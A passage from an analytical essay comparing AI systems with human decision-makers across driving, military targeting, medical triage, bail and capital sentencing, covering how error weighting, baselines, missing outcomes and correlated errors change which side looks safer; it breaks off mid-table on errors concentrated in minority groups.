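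Independent researchers have also found a large advantage for driverless cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Among these, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

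Nobody has calculated a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. If those figures existed, the calculation would be simple:

attentive drivers' crash rate = average crash rate × (their share of crashes ÷ their share of miles)

Suppose attentive, sober driving accounts for 90% of miles and 50% of injury crashes. Attentive, sober drivers would then have 2.09 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9), and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower. They would match Waymo only if that 90% of miles accounted for just 16% of injury crashes. That seems unlikely, especially since many crashes involve a careful driver who is hit by someone else. Waymo's cars therefore probably do better than careful drivers too, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

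### RAND's argument for accepting slightly safer cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued for a much lower standard. In *The Enemy of Good*, they compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve, allowing them early nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Early use can prevent deaths that would occur during the wait and help engineers improve the cars.

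The main difficulty is that few drivers crash at the average rate. Suppose 90 careful drivers have 0.5 crashes each in a year, on average, and 10 reckless drivers have 5.5 each. The average across all 100 drivers is one crash. An automated car that is 10% safer than that average would have 0.9 crashes over the same distance.

| Who switches to the automated car (invented figures) | Crashes in a year |
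|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Everyone | 90 |
| Only the 10 reckless drivers | 54 |
| Only the 90 careful drivers | 136 |

If everyone switches to these cars, total crashes fall, but the careful drivers now ride in cars that crash nearly twice as often as they did. If only the careful drivers switch, total crashes rise by more than a third. A car as good as the careful drivers would not increase total crashes, whoever switched. This is a strong reason for regulators to prefer the careful driver as the standard, and for Britain's separate requirement that roads become safer overall.

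Supporters of RAND's position can answer that the higher standard takes longer to reach. In this example, each year of waiting means ten more crashes than if everyone had switched to the imperfect car. The British government makes a similar argument about delay, but uses it to reject any standard stricter than the careful driver's, not to justify accepting the average driver's. Early crashes could also frighten people away from automated cars, which would reduce the benefit of starting early.

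### Applying the driving standard to lethal force

Some of these methods could work for targeting. Militaries hold recordings of past incidents, and researchers could replay them as Olleja and colleagues replayed near-crashes. For example, they could give the data from the Vincennes to rested, well-trained crews who did not recognise the case, and count how many would have fired. An army could also copy the Dutch idea and define the careful analyst as someone good enough to train others. Either method would base the standard on measured human performance instead of an imagined person, at least for identifying targets, but would not settle whether a given number of civilian deaths was proportionate.

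There would be far less evidence about lethal decisions in war, though. The IIHS researchers could compare Waymo with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places, and a crash usually leaves damaged cars and witnesses who can report it. But casualty records omit most correct decisions and some of the mistakes. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three such crashes involving its own cars, and rare mistakes in war would be even harder to count.

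Very few road users try to make an automated car crash, but an enemy may set out to deceive a weapon. An enemy who learned that the weapon ignored certain movements, as the UN model ignores a car that drifts less than 0.375 metres, could hide an attack within them. Fighters could also dress as civilians or make civilians look like fighters. A reasonable commander who discovers such a trick will become more suspicious, but a model with fixed thresholds would keep applying the old rule until somebody changed it. A military version of the careful person would therefore need regular revision, drawing on people who had faced the enemy's latest methods.

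Caution also carries different risks in driving and in combat. A car that brakes too early usually delays its passengers by a few seconds, although it can cause a rear-end collision. A soldier who waits too long may die, and a missile-defence crew that waits too long may lose its ship. A driving regulator can therefore set a demanding standard without causing much harm or delay, while the reasonable commander has to balance the risk to civilians against the risk of not firing.

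RAND's argument is the hardest to transfer to weapons. It depends partly on cars improving with use, which requires somebody to notice their mistakes. An army that doesn't investigate its strikes could use a system slightly better than humans for years without finding out what the system got wrong. The people at risk also differ. Passengers can refuse to ride in an automated car, and pedestrians can vote for the government that regulates it, but civilians in a war zone usually have no say in which weapons a foreign army considers safe enough.

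## Which mistakes count and how much

People who agree on the comparison class can still reach opposite verdicts because they count different mistakes. In war, a soldier can mistake a civilian for a fighter, or attack someone he knows is a civilian. He can kill bystanders in a lawful attack on a real target. He can also miss a fighter whom the law allowed him to attack.

Suppose that soldiers and an autonomous weapon face the same situations, with the following results.

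| Invented figures | Soldiers | Autonomous weapon | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians honestly mistaken for fighters | 20 | 26 | 20 against 26 |
| Civilians attacked deliberately | 8 | 0 | 28 against 26 |
| Bystanders killed in lawful attacks | 40 | 45 | 68 against 71 |
| Fighters missed | 60 | 30 | 128 against 101 |

The result changes with every row. Soldiers do better when only honest mistakes count. The weapon does better once deliberate attacks are added, soldiers do better again once bystanders are added, and the weapon does clearly better once missed fighters are added.

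Deliberate attacks on civilians belong in the count if the weapon would replace the soldiers who commit them. A machine doesn't act out of anger, but a commander who wants to kill civilians can send a machine to do it, so the table's zero for deliberate attacks by machines assumes a law-abiding commander. Decision-support software leaves the soldiers in place, and they may still commit these crimes. An evaluator who counts crimes only for soldiers working without the software therefore credits the software with preventing crimes it may not prevent.

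Leaving out bystanders can greatly reduce the human total, because CNA's analysts attributed only about half of the incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. But the number of bystanders killed also depends on warhead size and on how many deaths a commander will accept. If the autonomous weapon carries a smaller warhead, giving soldiers the same one might save as many lives. An evaluator who wants to forecast total harm should include bystanders, but one who wants to compare judgment should first give both sides the same munitions.

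Missing a fighter breaks no rule, but it matters to a commander because that fighter may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. The final total in the table counts each missed fighter the same as a dead civilian, which few people would accept.

### Giving mistakes different weights

An evaluator can avoid treating all mistakes as equal by calculating a weighted cost:

weighted cost = w × false positives + false negatives

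Here w is the number of missed targets that the evaluator considers as bad as one civilian object wrongly marked as military.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 objects are military. The AI misses 5 of them and wrongly marks 27 civilian objects as military. People miss 30 and wrongly mark 9. The AI makes fewer errors in total, 32 against 39, but three times as many of the kind that endangers civilians.

| Value of w (invented example) | Cost of the AI's errors (27w + 5) | Cost of people's errors (9w + 30) |
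|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 39 |
| 2 | 59 | 48 |
| 10 | 275 | 120 |

The weighted totals are equal when 27w + 5 = 9w + 30, which gives w = 25 ÷ 18, or about 1.4. Anyone who thinks that wrongly marking a civilian home is at least twice as bad as missing an enemy truck should prefer people in this example. Comparing the raw totals is also a value judgment, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad (w = 1).

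The break-even weight also depends on how common targets are. The AI in the example misses 5% of military objects and wrongly marks 3% of civilian ones, while people miss 30% and wrongly mark 1%. If those rates stay the same, the results change as follows.

| Military objects per 1,000 (invented example) | AI errors | Human errors | The AI costs more if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2 | 12.9 | 0.13 |
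| 100 | 32 | 39 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 40 | 155 | 12.5 |

The same system could therefore be a good choice against an armoured division in open country and a bad one against a few insurgents in a city, even if it were equally accurate in both.

Engineers can often change the balance of errors too. Many recognition systems give each object a score and mark it as military if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold protects more civilian objects but misses more targets. If a higher threshold made the AI in the original example wrongly mark 9 civilian objects as military and miss 20 targets, it would beat people at any weight, because it would endanger no more civilians and miss fewer targets. Evaluators should therefore agree on w before the test and set the threshold to suit it, because choosing w after seeing the results would let them choose the winner.

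A single weight still treats marking an empty shed as a target as no less serious than marking a full ambulance, so an evaluator may need several weights. Some marked objects may also never be struck. If human reviewers rejected two-thirds of the AI's 27 false positives and none of its correct detections, only 9 false positives would remain, but reviewers with automation bias might reject far fewer.

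### Limits on triage errors in American trauma care

Trauma specialists in the United States set separate limits for the two mistakes ambulance crews can make when deciding whether an injured person needs a specialised trauma centre. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets of at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. Under-triage here is the share of seriously injured patients whom crews take to an ordinary hospital. Over-triage is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom they take to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The limit on under-triage is stricter because it is the more dangerous mistake.

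If 100 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt, crews can miss 5 of them and take 315 others to a trauma centre unnecessarily while staying within both limits. That is 63 unnecessary trips for each missed patient, but specialists don't necessarily consider 63 such trips exactly as bad as one missed patient. A system that misses 5 patients and sends 315 others unnecessarily meets both limits, while one that misses 6 and sends 90 does not. Yet when errors are weighted by severity, the first system scores better only if one missed patient is worse than 225 unnecessary trips. Limits are easier to enforce than weights, but a system can fail them by narrowly missing one target, however well it does on the other.

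Crews usually meet the official limit on over-triage but exceed the limit on under-triage by a wide margin. A systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. Among children, under-triage reached 51% in some studies. Software with 10% under-triage would be a large improvement on present crews but would still fail the official standard, so whether it is good enough depends on whether the baseline is the crews or the standard.

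### How often emergency departments get triage wrong

The largest measurement of emergency department triage covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated that staff rated the patient wrongly in 32.2% of visits. Staff over-triaged the patient in 28.9% of visits and under-triaged in 3.3%, or almost nine over-triages for each under-triage.

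The low under-triage figure, about 3% of all visitors, is misleading on its own because most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill. Staff failed to recognise 34% of the patients who were.

Sax and colleagues judged each rating by the care the patient later received. If a nurse gave a patient a middle rating and doctors then had to perform a lifesaving procedure, the rating counted as under-triage. If a patient with the same rating needed fewer than two types of test or treatment, it counted as over-triage. This method can score millions of decisions, but it relies on hindsight, whereas a legal standard would depend on what a careful nurse could have known at the time. The rating may also influence the care used to check it, since doctors may order more tests for a patient the nurse has called urgent.

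The under-triage rate was also three times as high at some hospitals as at others, so the same software could be better than the staff at one hospital and worse than the staff at another.

### Tests of AI triage by direction of error

A study of 1,505 children in Istanbul in spring 2025 shows how the weight given to different mistakes can change the comparison between AI and nurses. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, gave two AI models each child's age, sex, symptoms, chronic illnesses and vital signs. They scored the models and the nurses against the urgency ratings of paediatric specialists, who did not know the nurses' decisions. Few of the mistakes were likely to be lethal, because the study excluded children who arrived by ambulance or were injured, and none of the rest was in the most urgent category.

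| Who rated the children | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | All errors | High-risk children recognised (of 129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 519 | 187 | 706 | 48 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 223 | 137 | 360 | 107 |
| Grok 3 | 250 | 547 | 797 | 126 |

ChatGPT 4o made fewer under-triages and fewer over-triages than the nurses, so it did better however the two are weighted. Grok 3 made 269 fewer under-triages than the nurses but 360 more over-triages, or 91 more errors overall, so it did better only if one under-triage counts as more than about 1.34 over-triages (360 ÷ 269). Most doctors would probably set the weight higher than that. But Grok 3 was wrong by two or more urgency levels in 75 cases, compared with 27 for the nurses, so penalising large errors heavily could put the nurses ahead again.

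Most of the errors by nurses in Istanbul were under-triage, while most of those by staff in California were over-triage. Some of that difference may arise because one study judged triage against specialists' opinions and the other against later treatment. But a developer who could choose either group as the human baseline could make the same cautious software appear to catch patients whom humans miss or to increase crowding.

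A single model can err in different directions on different questions. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. On average, the models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had. But when predicting which patients the doctors would admit, ChatGPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of those admitted. Qwen 3 identified about 79%, but also wrongly predicted admission for about 43% of the patients the doctors did not admit.

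When a chatbot advises the public, no nurse corrects its mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) and over-triaged 83 of 128 cases that people could have monitored at home (65%). The 64 emergencies were variants of only four written cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged emergencies. In an additional test on textbook emergencies such as strokes, the chatbot gave 128 responses and under-triaged none. Combining the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192).

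A chatbot's answer format also affects what counts as a mistake. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when the original instructions made them choose one of four letters, and 50% of the time when they answered rewritten versions of the cases in their own words. In all the apparent failures with free-form answers, the models recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers had placed in the category "within 24–48 hours". Whether that advice is a potentially fatal mistake depends on the patient, and a four-point scale cannot capture the difference.

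Other chatbots mostly err toward caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and that 97% of all their errors were over-triages. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, but the 2% may be low partly because the study that found it used a narrower definition based on harm.

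In a test limited to urology, newer models rarely confused emergencies with less urgent cases. Cai, Bi and colleagues tested six models on 50 written cases, half of them emergencies (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, August 2026). Four models recognised every emergency, and the weakest recognised 93%. None sent more than 4% of the other cases to an emergency department. An evaluator who counted only missed emergencies (under-triage) could not tell the best models apart from a rule that sent every patient to an emergency department, even though that rule would be wrong about every patient without an emergency.

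Those cases were complete, tidy descriptions from a narrow field, and no doctors or nurses took the test for comparison. A response could also triage correctly and still be unsafe. About 3% of the responses contained a dangerous error, such as unsafe advice on self-treatment or advice that could delay care.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

The error counts above assume that each case has a correct answer, but experts often disagree. Fifty clinicians rated the psychiatric cases that Weilnhammer and colleagues used, and pairs who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. Disagreement can be harder to resolve on a battlefield, where a medic may have to choose between one patient who will probably die anyway and two with less serious injuries.

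DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to evaluate algorithms for such decisions, starting with battlefield triage. Researchers compare each algorithm with trusted human decision-makers instead of scoring it against an answer key. They identify attributes that influence how those people decide, then build algorithms that match those attributes. Other triage professionals review decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust with the task.

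DARPA took the idea partly from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about exactly where a tumour ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that radiologists draw.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives examples of such attributes in triage. The researchers chose six based on earlier studies and interviews with triage experts, including willingness to take risks, strict adherence to protocol, fairness and concern for doing the most good. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. A model passes by choosing the option that matches the level the researchers asked for, rather than a single right answer.

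Agreement with experts can show that an algorithm doesn't make choices no medic would defend, and that professionals might be willing to use it. If experts have good reasons that nobody has managed to write down, matching their decisions may be the best available test.

But agreement with human decisions doesn't prove that an algorithm is right. Half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centres, according to Newgard and colleagues. An algorithm that perfectly matched the people who decide where to send patients would score 100% for agreement while repeating their mistakes, and one that identified more of these patients would score lower.

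An algorithm's agreement score can also look superhuman simply because the algorithm always gives the majority answer. Suppose that in every case, 60% of experts would treat patient A first and 40% would treat patient B first. Two experts chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the algorithm agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. It predicts experts' choices better than an expert does, but it won't necessarily save more patients.

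The result also depends on which experts the researchers choose. Army surgeons, civilian paramedics and local doctors might set different priorities, so choosing among them can change the baseline, just as choosing between tired and rested analysts can. Another weakness of measuring willingness to delegate is that people can trust a system that performs badly. Where data on outcomes such as survival are available, evaluators should report them alongside agreement.

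### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In bail and sentencing, a decision can make it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can later learn whether that person missed a court date, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what the person would have done. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017. Researchers have studied it most closely in bail decisions, although mistakes there are rarely lethal.

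A dangerous algorithm can look safe when outcomes are known only for the people judges released. Suppose judges detain most young defendants but release those whose parents come to court and promise to supervise them. Nearly all of the released ones return for trial. An algorithm that has data on age but not on parental supervision may rate all young defendants as low-risk and recommend releasing them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that training on observed outcomes changes what a model predicts. Here, it predicts what happens to defendants judges chose to release, not to defendants in general.

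Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, addressed the problem using records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk judges had to consider under New York law. They then relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others, even though the way the court assigns cases gives them broadly similar defendants.

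In a hypothetical example of this method, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, leaving 80. Researchers know whether each of those 80 appeared in court, because the lenient judge released them all. If 6 failed to appear, compared with 8 of the 80 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

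This comparison avoids guessing, but it can only test an algorithm that detains more people than the lenient judge. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the judge had detained. To estimate that, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, then checked how the results changed if the detained defendants were riskier. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

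Those two figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because they depend on filling in missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing so relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Judges may also have been trying to prevent harms other than missed court dates. A judge who releases someone likely to miss court and detains a violent man with a good attendance record looks incompetent if only attendance counts. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce violent crime too. That makes it less likely that other goals explain the judges' apparent mistakes, though the outcomes checked don't cover everything a judge might value, such as letting a parent stay with a child.

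Detention also needs a weight, because otherwise the best-scoring policy is to detain everyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes evaluations that assign a penalty both to detention and to outcomes such as missed court dates.

The missing outcomes are harder to recover when the decision is lethal. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect that a comatose patient will never wake, the patient dies and nobody can check the prediction. If an army kills a man because it expects him to plant a bomb, investigators may later find out whether he was a fighter, but not whether he would have planted the bomb.

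### Predictions of dangerousness in Texas death-penalty trials

Texas jurors can impose a death sentence only if they find that the defendant would probably commit further violence. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, which examined cases from 1974 to 1988, says this prediction determines whether the sentence is life or death. Prosecutors have often called psychiatrists and psychologists to make the prediction.

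Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* (2004) compared such predictions with prison disciplinary records. The organisation, which represents prisoners on death row, identified 155 inmates whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. Eight of them (5%) later committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. Another 31 had no disciplinary record, and the rest had broken rules in less serious ways, in some cases only by possessing jalapeños or refusing to shave.

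Texas Defender Service concludes that the experts were wrong 95% of the time, but that figure needs some caution. Death row restricts the opportunity for violence, and records include only the assaults that staff discovered. Executions also cut short the follow-up for 67 of the inmates, though these had served 12 years on average. The legal standard covers criminal violence in general, which is broader than serious assault. The study also left out defendants whom experts considered safe, so it can't measure how often experts missed a dangerous one.

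Even so, the experts set a very low standard for an AI to beat. Predicting that none of the 155 would commit a serious assault would have been wrong 8 times, compared with 147 for the experts. On these figures, the experts' predictions are better only if missing one violent inmate is worse than wrongly calling about 18 others dangerous (147 ÷ 8). Each wrong prediction of violence helped prosecutors obtain a death sentence, when the alternative was a long prison sentence rather than release.

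Jurors have not predicted violence any better. In *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*, Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham followed 115 men for an average of 15 years after Oregon juries had sentenced them to life or death for aggravated murder. The jurors' predictions had no relation to who became violent in prison. When jurors rejected the claim that a man would be violent, they were right 90% of the time, but only because about 90% of the men weren't violent.

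Lawyers and experts increasingly use risk-assessment tools to support predictions in capital trials, according to *Predictions of future dangerousness in capital murder trials*. Because serious violence is rare, even a much better tool would wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inmates will commit a serious assault, and that a tool far better than the Texas experts correctly classifies 80% of both the violent and the non-violent inmates. It would flag 80 violent inmates and 180 non-violent ones, so 69% of the people it flagged would not commit a serious assault.

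### Predicting behaviour and deciding what someone deserves

Better predictions would not settle whether a jury should sentence someone to death for crimes he hasn't committed, because that depends on what punishment is for. Texas Defender Service argues that such a sentence punishes people for acts they may never carry out. A defender of the Texas rule could reply that the defendant has already committed a capital murder, and that jurors may reasonably consider the safety of guards and other prisoners when choosing between two severe penalties.

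The same distinction arises in triage. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a medic who must choose between an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop him. A language model with ordinary instructions treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When the researchers told the model to consider what people deserve, it treated the other person first because of that person's "moral merit". The patients' chances of survival had not changed, so an evaluator who counted the second answer as under-triage would be assuming that only medical need should matter.

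An evaluator can score a prediction about whether a defendant will attack another prisoner if the defendant lives long enough to test it, but later events can't show whether he deserved to die. If a program recommended the same sentences as jurors, that would show only that it agreed with them, including in any cases they had decided unjustly.

Gerald Mason killed two police officers in California in 1957 and escaped. He then married, raised a family and ran several businesses in South Carolina. He committed no further crimes, according to the lawyer David Bruck's foreword to *Deadly Speculation*. Mason pleaded guilty in 2003, at age 69, after a fingerprint check identified him. If the police had caught him in 1957 and the jurors had been given a perfect risk tool, they would have known that he would never kill again, but they would still have had to decide what he deserved for two murders.

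## Equal error rates with different patterns of error

A group of analysts and an AI system can make the same number and kinds of mistakes but differ in when the mistakes happen and whom they harm. One reason is error correlation, the tendency of mistakes to occur together because decisions share a cause, such as the same model or the same faulty intelligence report.

### How correlation changes the worst day

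Suppose a person or system makes n decisions a day, each with probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between any two mistakes is r. If r is 0, a mistake in one decision has no bearing on the next. If r is 1, either every decision that day is wrong or none is. The expected number of mistakes is np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how much the number changes from day to day, is:

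variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

This follows from scoring each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each of the n scores has a variance of p(1 − p), and these sum to np(1 − p). Each score also has a covariance of rp(1 − p) with each of the n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1)rp(1 − p). The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives a typical distance from the average.

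| Correlation (1,000 decisions, 2% error rate) | Expected mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

If errors are independent, about 95% of days have between 11 and 29 mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors makes the standard deviation seven times as large, because 1,000 decisions form almost half a million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance.

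A system with a correlation of about 0.05 might make 13 mistakes a day on 19 days out of 20 and 153 on the twentieth, when there is fog. Another system with about the same correlation might make 19 mistakes a day for 999 days and get all 1,000 decisions wrong on the next. Both average about 20 mistakes a day, so an evaluator needs more than the error rate and the correlation to know how bad the worst day could be.

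Correlation also makes tests less informative. At a correlation of 0.05, a day's 1,000 decisions give an evaluator about as much information about the error rate as 20 independent decisions (1,000 ÷ 50.95). A test on a single clear day could therefore make the first system look a third safer than it is.

### Noise and shared mistakes among people

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem. Some of it is between people, as when one judge is generally harsher than another or gives more weight to a particular fact. The rest is between occasions, as when a doctor would diagnose the same patient differently in the afternoon than in the morning.

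Much of the evidence concerns prison sentences and other non-lethal penalties. For *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed American federal judges about 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in judges' overall severity explained 21%. Most of the rest came from judges weighing the same facts, such as a criminal record, differently. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by four years on average, according to the Swiss bank UBS, which interviewed Kahneman.

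Judges may not think hard about a short, invented case. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by studying a Polish exam that affects candidates' careers. Each of 232 candidates for judicial posts had six and a half hours to read the same file of more than 100 pages and give a sentence in writing. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that, for one offender, 54% chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would choose different types of punishment about 61% of the time.

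Such differences partly cancel out over many cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges' average sentences across similar real caseloads in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*. Two typical federal judges differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87, and by 11% (3.9 months) after sentencing guidelines came in. In the hypothetical cases, the typical gap was more than half the average sentence. The two studies used different cases, but some of the contrast is to be expected, since a judge who is harsh on fraud may be lenient on robbery. A court's average can therefore be steady even though each defendant's sentence depends heavily on who hears the case.

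Human errors are also correlated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, attribute this to shared culture, common biases and overlapping information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to underrate candidates with foreign accents. In war, a false report that fighters are using ambulances could mislead every crew that reads it, much as one operator's report of an F-14 misled others aboard the Vincennes. Assuming that r is zero for people and high for machines would be unfair, and nobody appears to have measured it for either in real targeting.

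### One model repeating one mistake

Analysts each have their own habits, but all copies of a model share the same ones, so they can fail in the same way at once. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the military analyst Paul Scharre, gives an example from ordinary software. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A simultaneous failure like this is much less likely among people, since eight pilots would be very unlikely to fall ill at the same moment.

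In laboratory tests with no lives at stake, AI models often repeated their own errors exactly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports tests in which models that process both images and text had to follow a path and name a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw the same images three times. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There were too many possible wrong sequences for chance to explain this, so running the same model again is a poor way to check its work.

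Switching to a different model has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes can also be more likely to persist when the input changes. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), researchers altered images that a model had already misread. Under one set of alterations, the model repeated its wrong answer 61% of the time when at least three-quarters of models from other families had given the same answer, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter had. Under a more diverse set of alterations, the figures were 19% and 6%.

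Models may get the same cases wrong because they share a flaw or because some cases are hard for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model tested got the same 823 images of skin lesions wrong, when chance would have produced about three such shared errors at most. The researchers consider both explanations, including overlapping training data and ambiguous images.

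Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on what the evaluator means by independence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are blurred, and each of two models gets a random half of the blurred ones wrong and all the others right. Each makes 50 mistakes, and they share about 25. An evaluator who ignores the blur would expect only 2.5 shared mistakes by chance, so the models would seem to have a common flaw. Accounting for the blur raises the expected number to 25, which matches the overlap. This matters because a different model might correct a shared flaw, but only a better camera would help with the blur.

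### Whether people and models fail on the same images

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people's mistakes with those of 16 standard image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car or dog. The networks classified the same pictures, which included silhouettes, line drawings and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

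Two observers who are usually right will agree often by chance, so Geirhos and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance. If the observers have accuracies a and b:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5, because they exceed chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 32. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

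On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with a network modelled on the primate visual system. The highest score for any two networks was 0.79, on line drawings.

These differences matter when one observer checks another. Suppose two observers label 1,000 images as military or civilian and each mislabels 50.

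| Pair of observers (invented 5% error rates) | Error consistency | Images both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair with independent errors | 0 | 2.5 |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 6 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 18 |
| Two networks | 0.79 | 40 |

A person who labelled the images without seeing the network's answers would disagree with about 44 of its 50 mistakes, while a second network might disagree with only 10. Mistakes that seem bizarre to people can therefore be an advantage in a team, because people are more likely to catch them. The advantage shrinks if automation bias leads the person to defer to the network. Someone would also have to settle about 88 disagreements, and the network would be right in half of them.

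In the newest comparison, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They grouped distorted images by how much the distortion reduced people's accuracy, to compare people and models at similar levels of difficulty. People still shared more mistakes with each other than with almost any model. Models that learn from both images and text were the most consistently similar to people.

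Xu and colleagues also found that models typically beat people on clear images, but that the models' accuracy fell less evenly than people's across types of distortion. This fits the sharp drop in some Maven models' success rate between Afghanistan and the Philippines. If a sudden drop like this affects every copy of a model on the same day, the copies' errors are correlated in the way that makes 153 mistakes possible when the average is 20.

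The models in that comparison, such as CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, and the images show everyday objects, so the scores may not apply to current military systems. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also explains that a model's error consistency with people necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%, because it has hardly any mistakes left to share. A low score for a very accurate model therefore doesn't mean that it fails in strange ways.

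### Errors concentrated on particular groups

Mistakes can be concentrated among certain people as well as on certain days. Suppose analysts and two models each assess 1,000 civilians, of whom 100 belong to a minority.

| Civilians wrongly marked as fighters (invented figures) | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 18 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| First model | 9 (1%) | 11 (11%) | 20 (2%) |
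| Updated model | 4 (0.4%) | 11 (11%) | 15 (1.5%) |

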